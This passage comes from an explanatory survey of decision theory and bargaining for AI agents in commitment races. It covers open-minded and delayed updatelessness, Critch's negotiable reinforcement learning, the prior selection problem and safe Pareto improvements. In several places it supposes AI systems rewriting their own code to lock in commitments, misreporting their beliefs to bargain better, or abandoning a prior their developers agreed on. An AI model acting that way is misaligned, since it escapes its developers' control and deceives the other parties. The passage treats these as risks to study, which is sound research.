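- An *ex ante optimal* open-minded agent rebuilds its prior whenever it becomes aware of something new. It then follows the policy that this prior rates best, out of those that fit what it has already done.
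- An *unexploitable* open-minded agent does the same unless revising its policy would let an adversary profit from having made it aware. In that case it keeps its old policy.

The second and third kinds conflict in Alice's game. Suppose her rebuilt prior assigns the crazy type a probability above 1/10, so that an ex ante optimal Alice would swerve after seeing the other driver dare. A normal predictor foresees this and dares in order to make her think of crazy drivers, and she swerves.

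| Alice's version | Against the normal predictor | Against the crazy type | Expected payoff if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Ex ante optimal | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unexploitable | 0 | −10 | −2 |

In this game, the unexploitable Alice acts like the closed-minded one, though the two would act differently in a game where nobody gained from Alice's discovery. At c = 0.2, being exploitable leaves Alice worse off by 1 in the 80% of cases where she meets a normal predictor, and better off by 9 in the other 20%. By her own revised prior, she does better on average by letting some opponents take advantage of her. Macé and colleagues therefore prefer the ex ante optimal version.

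### Does open-mindedness restart the race?

Kokotajlo objected that this brings the commitment race back in another form. If agents revise their priors when they notice a strange strategy, others have a reason to adopt strange strategies in order to be noticed. A bully can threaten an open-minded agent, wait for the agent to think of bullies, and expect it to give in.

Defenders of the proposal replied that Alice is no worse off than if she had thought of everything at the start. If she had been aware of crazy drivers all along, and thought them common enough, she would have chosen to swerve, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of that too. Opponents can gain only by making her aware of something she would have wanted to know anyway.

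This answers the charge that Alice is making a mistake, but her opponent still gains by daring. The incentive to dare is weaker than against an updateful agent, as Kokotajlo partly conceded. Once Alice has crazy drivers in her prior, meeting another one doesn't change that prior, whereas an updateful Alice would give way every time.

Another reader suggested that Alice should have reserved some probability from the start for the possibility that all the hypotheses she had thought of were wrong. The defenders agreed that this would prevent some bad commitments. But it doesn't settle whether she should judge her commitment from the old prior or from a better one once she has a particular new hypothesis in mind.

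Open-mindedness can also prevent a crash between two updateless drivers who do not look at each other's programs. Suppose a driver starts out 97% sure that the other will swerve, then thinks of a stubborn type it had missed. If it gives that type a probability above about 2.3%, its confidence falls below the 94.7% it needs to dare. A crash requires both drivers to dare, so only one of them needs to think of the stubborn type in time. But a new idea can also make a driver bolder. A driver that starts out 93% sure the other will swerve would begin to dare if it thought of a type that always yields and gave that type a probability of 30%.

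### How to set the revised prior

All of this depends on how much probability the new hypothesis receives. Reverse Bayesianism, a popular rule in philosophy, requires the ratios between the old probabilities to stay the same, but it doesn't determine the probability of the new hypothesis. Suppose Alice had given 80% to normal predictors and 20% to timid ones. After thinking of the crazy type, she could move to 76% normal, 19% timid and 5% crazy, or to 40%, 10% and 50%. Both revisions keep the ratio of normal to timid at four to one, but she would dare after the first and swerve after the second.

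Macé and colleagues also report an objection to the rule itself, which is that becoming aware of a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. For example, if Alice realises that drivers who never yield would have done well in the past, she may conclude that few timid drivers survived alongside them.

Under the principle of indifference, Alice treats all her hypotheses as equally likely, so with one normal and one crazy type, she gives the crazy type a probability of 1/2. But the answer depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If she distinguished twelve kinds of normal predictor, she would give the crazy type only 1/13, which is below the threshold, and would dare. Macé and colleagues think it is slightly more realistic for her to consider what kinds of evolution shape her potential opponents. That approach draws on facts about the world, but two agents could easily disagree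 about them.

Two open-minded agents can therefore consider the same possibilities but assign them different probabilities. If one rebuilds its prior with crazy drivers at 5% and the other at 20%, they still choose different policies. DiGiovanni's distinction between decision theories and decision procedures applies here, because two agents may accept open-minded updatelessness as the ideal but think of different possibilities before they commit, or use different principles to weigh the same ones.

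The proposal's defenders can reply that their stated aim is to stop early AI systems from making catastrophic commitments while they know very little, not to make priors agree. A commitment that an agent can revisit is less dangerous even if its opponent's prior is quite different. In the discussion of Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), one defender added that an agent may also revise its prior after reflecting on general principles for setting priors, and that this reflection would lead agents to an objective prior if there is one. Macé and colleagues say it isn't clear that any such principles exist.

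### Learning eventually

Demski's essay defends open-mindedness with a different argument. ("UDT" in its title stands for updateless decision theory.) He imagines Omega coming back every week to demand another $100 over the same coin toss. The first payment looked worthwhile because the coin might have landed the other way. By the usual calculation, the hundredth looks just as worthwhile, and the agent should keep paying for as long as Omega keeps asking. Demski expects many readers to feel by then that they are wasting money on a world that never existed, and to feel this even more strongly if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

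He also describes a Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for having an updateful policy. An updateless agent whose prior gives Lizard World enough weight will refuse to pay Omega on Earth, even though it can see that it is on Earth. Even a prior probability of 1% is enough if the lizards' reward is above $44,550, because 1% of that sum equals 99% of the $450 the agent would expect from paying Omega.

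An agent needs a broad prior to learn about unfamiliar environments, and a broad prior will contain many such worlds. One reader replied that a strange prior can mislead any agent. For example, someone who believes that God rewards people after death for avoiding apples may never eat one. Demski thinks the updateless agent has the worse problem, because it goes on weighing Lizard World, which an updateful agent can dismiss by looking around. Another reader suggested that worlds with opposite rewards might cancel out. Demski admitted that he had overstated how often such worlds would control an agent's behaviour, but he doubted that everything would cancel.

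*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* considers a condition called *eventual learning*. Let P₀ be the agent's original prior and Pₜ its fully updated beliefs at time t. At time t, the agent follows the policy that is best under P_f(t), where f(t) never decreases and grows without limit. If f(t) were always 0, the agent would be fully updateless, and if f(t) = t, it would be fully updateful. For f between these two cases, the agent learns with a delay.

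For example, suppose the agent delays updating, so that in week t it has updated only on the first t/10 weeks, rounded down. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent always pays, because it has not yet updated on the latest toss. If Omega instead asks each week for payment on the coin from week 1, the agent pays nine times and stops in week 10.

Delayed learning would bring two agents' priors closer together than open-mindedness would, because their shared experience gradually becomes part of the prior each one acts on. The two observers from earlier watch a driver swerve in 90% of its games, one starting with a firm estimate of 97% and the other with a weak estimate of 50%. With the same delay, after 1,000 games they would act on what they had learned from the first 100. If the driver swerved in 90 of those, their estimates would be 93.5% and 89.2%. The first observer, who would originally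 have dared against this driver, would now swerve.

But delayed learning rewards opponents who commit very early. If a driver committed to daring long ago and made sure that Alice knew, that commitment is now part of the evidence she acts on, and she will swerve. Soto made a similar but more general objection that updating on which beliefs one endorses is still updating, so an opponent may find a way to punish it, and that no rule can separate safe updates from unsafe ones in advance. Demski accepted that his approach has to assume some of these cases away. He hoped for a theory under which an agent accepts Omega's repeated bet some of the time, and so gets part of the benefit without sacrificing too much in the losing branch.

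### Hypotheses as parties to a bargain

One way to get such an intermediate answer is to treat the agent's hypotheses as parties in a negotiation. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega will visit five times about the same coin flip. If the agent's policy is to pay on k visits, it ends up with 500 − 100k dollars on heads and 500 + 1000k on tails. Ordinary updateless choice maximises the average of these two amounts, so the agent pays all five times and has nothing left on heads. Nash bargaining with a fallback of $0 instead maximises their product, which is 600,000 for one payment, 750,000 for two and 700,000 for three, so the agent pays twice. Demski gets the same result in a version with a prize of $10,000.

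Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) develops this idea into a specific proposal. Its motivating example is an AI that must find out whether people value puppies or rainbows. The AI gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, and it will quickly learn which is true once switched on. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If only the actual world counts, an updateless AI makes whatever people turn out to value, as anyone would want, because that policy is worth 95 on average and always making rainbows is worth 50.

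A problem arises if each hypothesis also assigns value to what the AI would have done in the other world. Always making rainbows then has a 50% chance of being worth 200, for an average of 100. Making whatever people value still averages 95, as does making the opposite, so the updateless AI makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies.

Demski's solution takes the updateful policy as the fallback and selects the policy with the largest product of gains over it, with one gain per hypothesis. In this example, no policy can raise the value under one hypothesis without lowering it under the other, so the agent keeps the fallback and the people who want puppies get puppies. This policy also maximises expected value under a prior that assigns rainbows a probability of 9/19 instead of 1/2. Demski calls this kind of prior "fair", as opposed to the agent's "honest" one.

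Some readers were unconvinced. One argued that if both hypotheses really care equally about both worlds, then rainbows are the right choice, because they take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that the bargain protects people's true values, whatever they are, from a policy that might ignore them completely. He also pointed out a weakness in his proposal. If one hypothesis values exactly what another disvalues, no policy benefits both, so the product of the gains is always zero and the method can't choose between the fallback and a policy that is better for all the other hypotheses.

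Suppose Alice applies the method to Chicken and treats "my opponent is normal" and "my opponent is crazy" as separate hypotheses. Her updateful fallback is to swerve when the other driver dares, which gives her −1 in both cases. To do better against the normal predictor, she would have to dare in return at least 10% of the time, which would lower her payoff against the crazy type to −1.9 or worse. No policy improves on the fallback under both hypotheses, so she swerves however unlikely she thinks crazy drivers are.

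If Alice instead treats her opponent's type as a detail within a single hypothesis, she has no bargain to make, and the threshold is 1/10 again. An agent's behaviour therefore depends on how it divides its uncertainty into hypotheses, and two agents may do this differently. Agents that divide it by type of opponent will avoid many crashes, but they do so by giving way to any opponent that has visibly committed itself.

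### Updating on computations but not on observations

In a simpler compromise, the agent updates on everything it works out by thinking, but stays updateless about what it observes. It still pays Omega when the coin lands heads, because it learned the result by observation. It refuses the bet on the digit of pi, a loss that the reader who suggested this rule was willing to accept. In return, the agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. This would remove one of the main pressures in a commitment race, where an agent may rush to bind itself because it fears what it will conclude.

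The first of Soto's two objections is that the line between computation and observation isn't sharp, as the philosopher W. V. Quine argued about the related line between truths of meaning and truths of fact. An agent can calculate a digit of pi or look it up in a table. In Chicken, Alice might run Bob's program or watch his car to learn that he will dare. Under the rule, she should swerve if she ran the program but might dare if she watched the car, although she learned the same thing. The rule's supporter replied that one can define the boundary for any particular agent by specifying its channel of observation, and that agents could discuss the unclear cases.

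Soto's second objection would hold even if everyone agreed on the boundary. An agent that updates on its own reasoning will yield when it works out that its opponent is sure to dare. An opponent that is updateless even about its reasoning can exploit this by committing before it has thought much. The rule is safe if nearly everyone follows it, but each agent has to guess whether the others will. The rule's supporter suggested that an agent could protect itself by making binding commitments where needed. Soto answered that the agent would have to choose these commitments before it had thought much, which brings back the original problem. But he thinks it very likely that almost all deliberation is safe in practice, because of the habits of thought and the values that agents happen to have.

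One advantage of this compromise is that agents with different priors will come to agree on mathematical questions if they keep calculating, because those questions have the same answers for everyone. But their disagreement about which kinds of opponent exist is partly empirical, and on empirical questions the rule requires each agent to keep its prior.

### Harmless information and full updating

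Other researchers have looked for settings where the trade-off hardly matters. A pseudonymous researcher, Diffractor, has unpublished results which, according to Soto, show that updateless policies are not very hard to compute and do well in the long run. The results depend on the environment containing little information that is harmful to learn. Theories of trial-and-error learning often make a comparable assumption, that the environment contains no traps from which the learner can never recover. Without that assumption, no amount of exploration is sure to be worth the risk.

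The assumption is reasonable for an agent that studies the weather, but least plausible for one that bargains with opponents who react to what it has learned, as Alice's program does when it penalises Bob for looking. Diffractor's results may therefore show that updateless agents can do well in ordinary situations, but they don't show what happens when two such agents make incompatible demands.

Daniel Herrmann argues instead that agents should stop reasoning about counterfactuals and update on everything. Of all the positions here, this one does the most to bring agents' working beliefs together, because they ignore nothing they have both observed. Such an agent would also swerve if it saw its opponent dare. However, it would refuse to pay Omega and would give way to anyone who commits first.

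### Would an agent keep to the compromise?

An agent might not keep a rule that makes it learn more than a fully updateless agent would. If it expects to update at a bad moment, it would prefer to commit to a policy now, and it may do so if it can rewrite its own code. A decision theory "tiles" if an agent using it would not want to replace it.

Macé and colleagues give three reasons why an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded. Open-mindedness may take more computation, or the agent may fear that it will end up with beliefs or preferences it does not now endorse. The third reason is the most worrying in a conflict. Other agents may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment. Alice is harder to predict if her opponent must work out everything she might think of than if she always dares.

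Full updatelessness may not be stable either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which several versions of updateless decision theory tile. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a note on an alignment website, the paper's theorem shows that an agent following the simplest version does not strictly prefer to modify itself. But the theorem assumes that the agent has a coherent prior and is logically omniscient, so it would already know the trillionth digit of pi. The note tries to replace omniscience with a weaker condition on a logical inductor, under which one of the theorem's other assumptions needs to hold only approximately.

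A reader of Demski's 2024 essay raised a further doubt. A person's decision about how to program an AI resembles other people's decisions, but the AI's own decision a thousand years later may resemble those of other superintelligences. An agent that cares about such resemblances might not want its later self to choose freely, even if both are updateless. Demski agreed that a theorem would probably have to rule this out by assumption.

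*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* argues that an agent should keep updating at least until it is more intelligent than its designers and knows more than they do. An agent that becomes updateless earlier will make sacrifices for worlds that its designers already know are not real, and its beliefs will never fully merge with theirs. The essay suggests that there is probably no fully specified objective prior that would prevent this, and proposes either preventing young agents from modifying themselves or designing them not to want to.

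Such a delay would also bring the priors of different systems closer together. But it requires restraint from every developer, because a system that is still learning is at a disadvantage if it meets one that has already committed.

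## Agreeing on one joint policy despite different priors

Two agents with different priors can avoid conflict if they can agree on a joint policy that specifies what both of them will do. They do not need to share a prior, because each agent evaluates the policy by its own probabilities, and they may approve of it for different reasons. Such a policy is easier to find when the agents disagree about the world than when they disagree about each other.

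### When both sides expect to win

Suppose two sides want a resource worth 100, and fighting over it would leave each of them 10 worse off. Each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, so it expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from fighting and won't settle for less. Their minimum demands add up to 120, so no division of the resource can meet both. If they agreed on which side had the 70% chance, that side would want at least 60 and the other at least 20. These demands would add up to 80, leaving 20 to bargain over, which is the combined loss they avoid by not fighting.

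Political scientists call this problem mutual optimism. A little of it does no harm, because both sides will accept less to avoid the losses from fighting. In this example, a peaceful division exists whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 120% or less. If each side's losses from fighting were 20 instead of 10, two sides that each gave themselves a 70% chance of winning would be only just willing to settle on 50 each.

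The two estimates may differ because one side knows something the other does not. James Fearon (1995), writing on why rational states go to war, pointed out that states have incentives to misrepresent private information such as their military strength. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example in which country 1 proposes how to divide a territory without knowing whether country 2 is weak or strong.

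Suppose the prize and costs are the same as above, and country 2 would win 40% of the time if weak and 70% if strong. It accepts an offer of 30 if weak, but no less than 60 if strong. Country 1 does better on average by offering 30 as long as it thinks the chance that country 2 is strong is below 60%. That offer leads to war whenever country 2 is strong.

A strong country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but in the example it keeps them out because they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack by surprise. Under the proposed remedy, conditional disclosure, each side uses a device that reveals that side's secrets only if the other side's device will do the same and stick to the agreed actions. Otherwise, the device keeps the secrets and punishes the other side. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that these devices make every efficient outcome an equilibrium,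 as long as each side expects to get at least what it could secure while the others punished it.

AI agents might do this by placing copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's code. The copies report only what the devices would do and reveal, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else. Di Giovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor AI systems are currently transparent enough for this.

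Their theorem also assumes that the players have a common prior. Disclosure gives both sides the same facts, but if their priors differ, they may still draw different conclusions. For example, if nobody has ever fought a war with these weapons, each side could inspect everything the other owns and still give itself a 70% chance of winning. Updateless agents may also have chosen policies that do not respond to what the other side discloses.

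### Bargaining without a common prior

The economist Muhamet Yildiz showed in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (2003) that whether excessive optimism delays agreement depends on how long the optimism lasts. He studies two players who divide a dollar that loses value with each round of delay. In every round, one randomly selected player makes an offer, and the other accepts or refuses it. The players have different beliefs about who will make future offers, and each knows what the other believes.

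Suppose the dollar loses 30% of its value each round, there are only two rounds, and each player is certain that it will make the last offer. Whoever makes that offer can take everything that is left, because the other player gets nothing by refusing. Each player therefore expects to get 70 cents by waiting and won't accept less in the first round, so they fail to agree in that round.

Now suppose there are four rounds, and each player is always certain that it will make all the remaining offers. It is easiest to work backwards:

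1. In round 4, whoever makes the offer takes everything.
2. In round 3, each player expects to take everything in round 4, so each wants 70% of the current dollar. They do not agree.
3. In round 2, both foresee that round 3 will fail. Waiting for round 4 is worth only 49% of the current dollar, so the player making the offer can give the other 49% and keep 51%.
4. In round 1, each player expects to get that 51% in round 2, which is worth about 36 cents now. Both can have this much, so they agree immediately.

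Yildiz proves a general version of this result. If both players know that they will remain optimistic for long enough, they agree at once, because each one's future stubbornness reduces what the other can gain by waiting. Ali (2006) describes the result as a theorem about two-sided bargaining. With more than two players, even lasting optimism can cause some delay.

The result changes if the players learn as they go. A player who expects events to prove it right also expects its opponent to notice and give in, so it may choose to wait. *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004) shows that both players can then calculate in advance the date on which they will agree. If they are patient enough, that date can be arbitrarily far away.

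For example, suppose each player initially gives itself an 80% chance of making any particular offer, and gives this estimate as much weight as ten observed rounds. If each round of delay reduces the value by 1%, Yildiz's results imply that they will settle after at most 13 rounds. At that point, their estimates of their own chances still add up to about 126%. The excess over 100% would take 584 rounds to become negligible by his definition. They settle much earlier because, by round 13, each player's beliefs change too slowly for its opponent to gain by waiting.

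This may not favour updateless agents, even though nobody has a reason to wait for an agent that will not change its mind. Yildiz's players accept any offer that is better for them than waiting, while an updateless agent may have committed to refusing 49 cents. His players also lose only time if they fail to agree. Yildiz notes that parties may hold out if they are optimistic about an outside option they expect to take later, although he extends his theorem to one example with such options. For the two sides that each expect 60 from a fight, the fight is an outside option they can take immediately.

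He also finds that a player's payoff rises with its own optimism. If beliefs were not common knowledge, players would try to gain a reputation for optimism, and he expects this would cause delays.

Another of Yildiz's papers, *Bargaining over risky assets*, shows that immediate agreement is always an equilibrium if the parties can write every Pareto-efficient arrangement into their deal. When their beliefs differ, such arrangements can include bets on what they disagree about. For example, the two sides that each expect to win could hold a simulated battle that both accept as accurate, and give the whole resource to the winner. Each side would expect 70 from this, compared with 60 from fighting. Both would also accept a smaller bet, as long as the winner got at least 75.

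### A joint policy that settles bets

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) works out what form every efficient joint policy must take when two parties, such as nations or companies, build one machine to act for both of them. The parties have different goals and different beliefs about what the machine will observe. Each knows the other's beliefs, and neither wants to revise its own any further.

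Critch proves that a joint policy is Pareto-efficient exactly when one can find starting weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative and adding up to 1, such that after any observations o the machine chooses the action a that maximises

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | o, a].

Here P₁(o) is the probability party 1's prior gave to those observations, given what the machine had done so far. E₁[U₁ | o, a] is the value party 1 would now expect from the action, by its own beliefs. A party's current weight is therefore its starting weight multiplied by the probability its prior gave to what the machine has seen. As a result, the machine shifts weight toward the goals of the party that predicted better.

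The proof is fairly short:

1. The parties can choose between policies by lottery. An efficient policy must therefore maximise some weighted sum of the two parties' expected payoffs, where each party calculates its expectation from its own prior.
2. The same sum describes a single agent that is unsure which of two worlds it is in. With probability w₁, party 1's beliefs are true and party 1's goals are the ones to pursue. With probability w₂, the same holds for party 2.
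3. Such an agent updates in the ordinary way, so each observation makes the world that predicted it better more probable.
4. The probability of each world is that party's weight, so the weights change with the evidence.

If both parties have the same prior, they give the same probability to every observation, and their relative weights never change. This special case is an older theorem of Harsanyi's.

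Suppose A and B must share one resource, have equal starting weights, and each value the resource in proportion to how much they get. A gives some event a probability of 0.9, and B gives it 0.1. If the event happens, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the machine gives the whole resource to A. If the event does not happen, B gets everything. Before they learn whether the event happens, each party expects 0.9 of the resource, compared with 0.5 from an even split.

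In Critch's own example, two parties share a cake. Half is worth 20 to either party, and the whole is worth 30. If they bet the whole cake at the same probabilities, each expects 27, compared with 20 from an even split. Because the second half of the cake adds less value than the first, betting is worse than splitting when the disagreement is small. If A gave the event a probability of 0.6 and B gave it 0.4, each would expect only 18 from the bet, which is less than the 20 from splitting.

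Two drivers in Chicken could make a similar agreement, in which A dares and B swerves if the event happens, and the reverse if it does not. If A gives the event a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.1, each expects −0.1 from this bet. That is better than the −0.5 from both swerving, so drivers who would refuse to swerve together might accept the bet. The two overconfident drivers described earlier would accept it, because each gave 0.97 to the other swerving and so expected −0.3 from daring. To prefer daring to the bet, a driver must be more than 99% sure that the other will swerve, compared with 95% for an agreement to swerve together.

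*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) restates the theorem and tests a simple agent that follows it. The agent crosses a simulated frozen lake laid out as a grid. Party 1 wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Party 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that one move in five goes wrong.

On a lake where every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Party 1's prior had given those eight successes a probability of 1, while party 2's had given them only about 17%. On a slippery lake, the first move went wrong, and party 1's weight fell to zero because its prior had ruled this out. A party that is certain of something therefore risks losing all its influence over the agent.

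### Keeping the loser in the agreement

Desai and colleagues also estimated how well the losing party would expect to do at each stage of the run. On the lake where every move succeeded, party 2's expectations stayed high until the agent changed direction, then fell sharply. Desai and colleagues warn that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) extend the idea to contracts and treaties, and likewise note that it works only if the parties remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets have been settled.

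Suppose B has lost its bet and is due to get nothing. If B is updateful and thinks it could get something by fighting, it will want to break the agreement. A can foresee this, so A will not sign.

If B is updateless, it uses its prior to evaluate the policy of keeping the agreement. That prior gave B only a 10% chance of losing, so the policy is worth 0.9 of the resource to B in expectation. A policy of backing out after a loss would be worth more if A failed to notice it, but if A could predict it, A would not agree in the first place. B therefore accepts its loss for the same reason that an updateless agent pays Omega. Updatelessness can lead two drivers to crash, but here it leads B to keep a peaceful agreement. A binding contract would make updateful agents keep it too.

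Some compromises between learning and updatelessness would weaken this effect. For example, an agent that updates with a delay would abandon a long-running agreement once it had updated on losing the bet.

Updateful parties can make their agreement more stable by betting on an event that is evidence about who would win a fight. If B loses a simulated battle that it accepts as accurate, it no longer expects to win a real one, so it has little reason to attack. If B instead loses a bet on the colour of a cake, it learns nothing about its chances in a fight and may still expect to get 60 from one.

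### Bargaining over the weights

The theorem does not determine the starting weights. Critch points out that a machine serving only party 1 also satisfies it, with w₁ = 1, although no other party would agree to this. The parties still have to bargain over the weights, and they could make incompatible demands.

A large disagreement about the world makes this bargaining easier. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, every starting weight for A between 0.1 and 0.9 produces the same bet. If A insisted on getting the resource whatever happens, A would expect to gain only 0.1 more, and B would expect to get nothing. If the two parties agreed about the event, every gain for one would be an equal loss for the other.

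When the disagreement is small, equal starting weights can produce a lopsided deal. Suppose A thinks an event is 90% likely and B thinks it is 80% likely. With equal weights, A gets the whole resource if the event happens and B gets it otherwise, so A expects 90% of the resource and B expects only 20%. B would rather have an even split. Both can do slightly better than an even split if A gets about 59% of the resource when the event happens and B gets the rest, with B getting all of it when the event does not happen. Each party then expects about 53%.

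B might also lie about its beliefs. If it claimed to assign the event a probability of 0.91 and the weights stayed equal, the machine would give B the resource when the event happened. By B's true beliefs, its expected share would rise from 0.2 to 0.8. Critch's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the parties know each other's beliefs. He lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems, since parties may misstate their beliefs or exaggerate how well they would do without an agreement.

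Critch also leaves open what happens when one party has evidence the other lacks. If Bob has seen things that Alice has not, his beliefs should affect hers, and she may want to learn what he knows before betting against him. Critch suggests she could give up some of her weight in exchange for the information.

### Bets on the other side's behaviour

The drivers who crash disagree about each other's programs, so betting on those programs might seem natural. Suppose each still thinks the other would swerve with probability 0.97. Their joint policy could give A the right of way if B's program would have swerved on its own, and B the right of way if A's would have.

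This has a problem whether or not B has already chosen its program. If it has, B knows what the program does. The theorem requires the parties to know each other's beliefs, so A would know it too, and they would have nothing to bet on. If B has not chosen yet, it can ensure that A loses the bet by choosing a program that dares. A has the same incentive. The joint policy may still keep them from crashing, but if it fails, both will have programs that dare.

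Critch and Russell acknowledge that the parties usually continue to act in the world where their machine operates, and that accounting for this would require a more complicated model.

Betting on an event that neither side can influence is safer. But two agents might disagree only about how the other will bargain, which leaves them no such event to bet on. A joint policy can still have them toss a fair coin or agree to swerve together, but each option is worth only −0.5 to each driver, and drivers who are 97% sure that the other will give way would refuse both. The method therefore works best for disagreements about the world and helps less with the disagreements about opponents that make commitment races dangerous.

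### Are the gains real?

In the bet over the resource, each party expects to get 0.9 of it, and they cannot both be right. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, because the parties prefer the same arrangement for contradictory reasons. He doubted that such a shared preference shows that the arrangement is better.

In 2014, Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed a stricter test, which counts a change as an improvement only if everyone involved prefers it and there is at least one set of probabilities that would lead them all to prefer it if they shared it. The bet over the resource fails this test when compared with an even split. A gains only if the event's probability is above one half, and B gains only if it is below one half, so no shared probability would make both of them want the bet. In the cake example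 the bet is also wasteful, because giving each person half a cake produces a combined value of 40, while giving one of them the whole cake produces only 30.

However, the bet passes the test when the alternative is a fight. If a simulated battle accurately reflects a real one, each side has the same chance of getting the prize either way, and each avoids the loss of 10 from fighting. So both sides would prefer the simulation whatever probability they shared. In Chicken, the loser of the bet gets −1, which is better than the −10 from a crash.

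The objection is therefore strongest when the parties would otherwise divide the resource peacefully. If they have rejected an even split because both expect to do better by fighting, a bet may be the only peaceful arrangement they will accept. The bet could still harm the people an AI system represents, who might lose everything because of a prior they never chose. The parties can limit this harm by betting no more than they need to. In the example of the simulated battle, the loser can keep 25.

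### Choosing priors before deployment

Developers could also prevent some conflicts by agreeing on their systems' priors before deployment. Researchers who study cooperation between AI systems call the difficulty of reaching this agreement the prior selection problem. It arises even if the developers agree on what outcome would be fair, because systems that assign different probabilities to each other's hidden characteristics can still misjudge how each other will act.

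Suppose driver B announces that it has locked its steering wheel and can no longer swerve. Driver A cannot tell whether this is true. As with the "crazy" driver, A should swerve if it thinks the probability that B's wheel is locked is above 10%. B will lock its wheel only if it expects A to swerve. If B thinks A's estimate is 15% when it is really 5%, B locks its wheel, A doesn't swerve, and they crash.

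The two systems would avoid this crash if they used the same estimate and knew that they did. At 5%, B would expect A to dare and would leave its wheel unlocked. At 15%, A would swerve. The developers could choose either number, but B's developer would prefer 15% and A's would prefer 5%. Choosing a prior is therefore also a bargaining problem, though the developers can settle it before the systems are in a position to crash.

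Averaging the two systems' own estimates would not work well, because each has a reason to misreport. Suppose A's honest estimate is 8% and B reports 16%. The average is 12%, so A would have to swerve. If A reports 2% instead, the average falls to 9% and A can dare. The developers might do better to agree on a scoring rule that measures how well estimates fit the evidence both systems have seen, and have the systems use whichever estimate scores best. However, there may be very little evidence about high-stakes bargaining between AI systems, and many estimates could fit it equally well.

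The developers would also have to check that the systems use the agreed prior. A neural network has no separate list of probabilities that an inspector could read, and its behaviour may not reflect one coherent prior. Di Giovanni and Clifton see a similar problem with commitments, which may be hidden in a network's complex parameters. They doubt that independently trained systems would understand each other's commitments unless their developers had deliberately coordinated. A system that can modify itself might also abandon the agreed prior if a different one would let it bargain better.

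Developers who could coordinate closely enough to solve all of these problems might instead build one system together, as Critch hopes rival nations would. He warns that nations that cannot agree on a joint policy may end up in an arms race, which would leave them less time to make their separate systems safe. But competing developers may be unwilling to share control, or even to reveal how their systems work.

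Developers could still make a narrower agreement covering only the most dangerous encounters. Even in those encounters, the two systems' priors would not have to match exactly. In the example of the locked steering wheel, A could use an estimate of 12% and B an estimate of 30%, and they would still avoid a crash because both estimates are above the 10% threshold. Developers who cannot agree even on which side of the threshold to use would need a remedy that works without shared priors, such as a safe Pareto improvement, which changes how the systems bargain without leaving either side worse off.

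## Making incompatible demands less costly

Some agents will still make incompatible demands because their priors differ and nobody arranged a joint policy in time. But they could agree beforehand on what happens after a clash. For example, two drivers who are both determined to dare would each rather lose 1 than 10 when they meet.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed this idea in 2022 in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, use representatives to bargain over a territory between them. Neither country can say how likely the representatives are to bargain in any particular way. Oesterheld and Conitzer asked whether the countries could still change the representatives' instructions in a way that was sure not to hurt either country.

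Let f be a rule that replaces the agents' original programs, p, with new ones, f(p). The rule is a *safe Pareto improvement* if, for every possible p, each agent gets at least as much from f(p) as from p, and for at least one p some agent gets more. A rule that helps both agents only on average does not qualify, because the average depends on how likely each p is, and agents with different priors disagree about that.

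The simulated battle described earlier is one example, if it replaces a war that the two countries would otherwise have fought. If the countries agree on their chances of winning, a lottery with those odds would also work. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) suggests single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

The two sides do not have to agree on what is fair. The systems that went to war over the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky standards could keep their demands for 67 and 50 units and still replace the war with something less destructive. They do not have to settle on an equilibrium either. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) presents this second point as an advantage over proposals that add a better equilibrium to a game, since choosing between equilibria is an unsolved and arguably unsolvable problem.

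### A cheaper crash with the same incentives

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's framework, the original players can limit their representatives' options and tell them to value outcomes differently. Suppose two car owners playing Chicken use automatic drivers. The owners change "dare" so that if both cars dare, both stop just short of a collision and each owner pays a penalty. Each owner then loses 1 in total, but the owners tell the drivers to treat this outcome as a loss of 10.

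| What the cars do | Payoffs the automatic drivers use | Payoffs the owners receive |
|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | −0.5 each | −0.5 each |
| Only one dares | 0 for that car, −1 for the other | 0 for that owner, −1 for the other |
| Both dare | −10 each | −1 each |

The automatic drivers face the same payoffs as before, so they will dare exactly as often if they play games with the same payoffs in the same way. Neither owner can lose from the change, and both gain 9 whenever their cars would have crashed.

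A driver gets −1 when it swerves and the other dares, which is its least preferred efficient outcome. With the new rule, a crash is no worse for either owner than giving in completely.

Oesterheld later pointed out a gap in the argument for such changes. The changes improve on the original instructions, but an owner might do even better with a third set. For example, once B has agreed to the less harmful crash, A could tell its car to dare every time.

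### Surrogate goals

An agent can also protect itself without the other side's agreement by making its successor care about a *surrogate goal*, so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent itself values.

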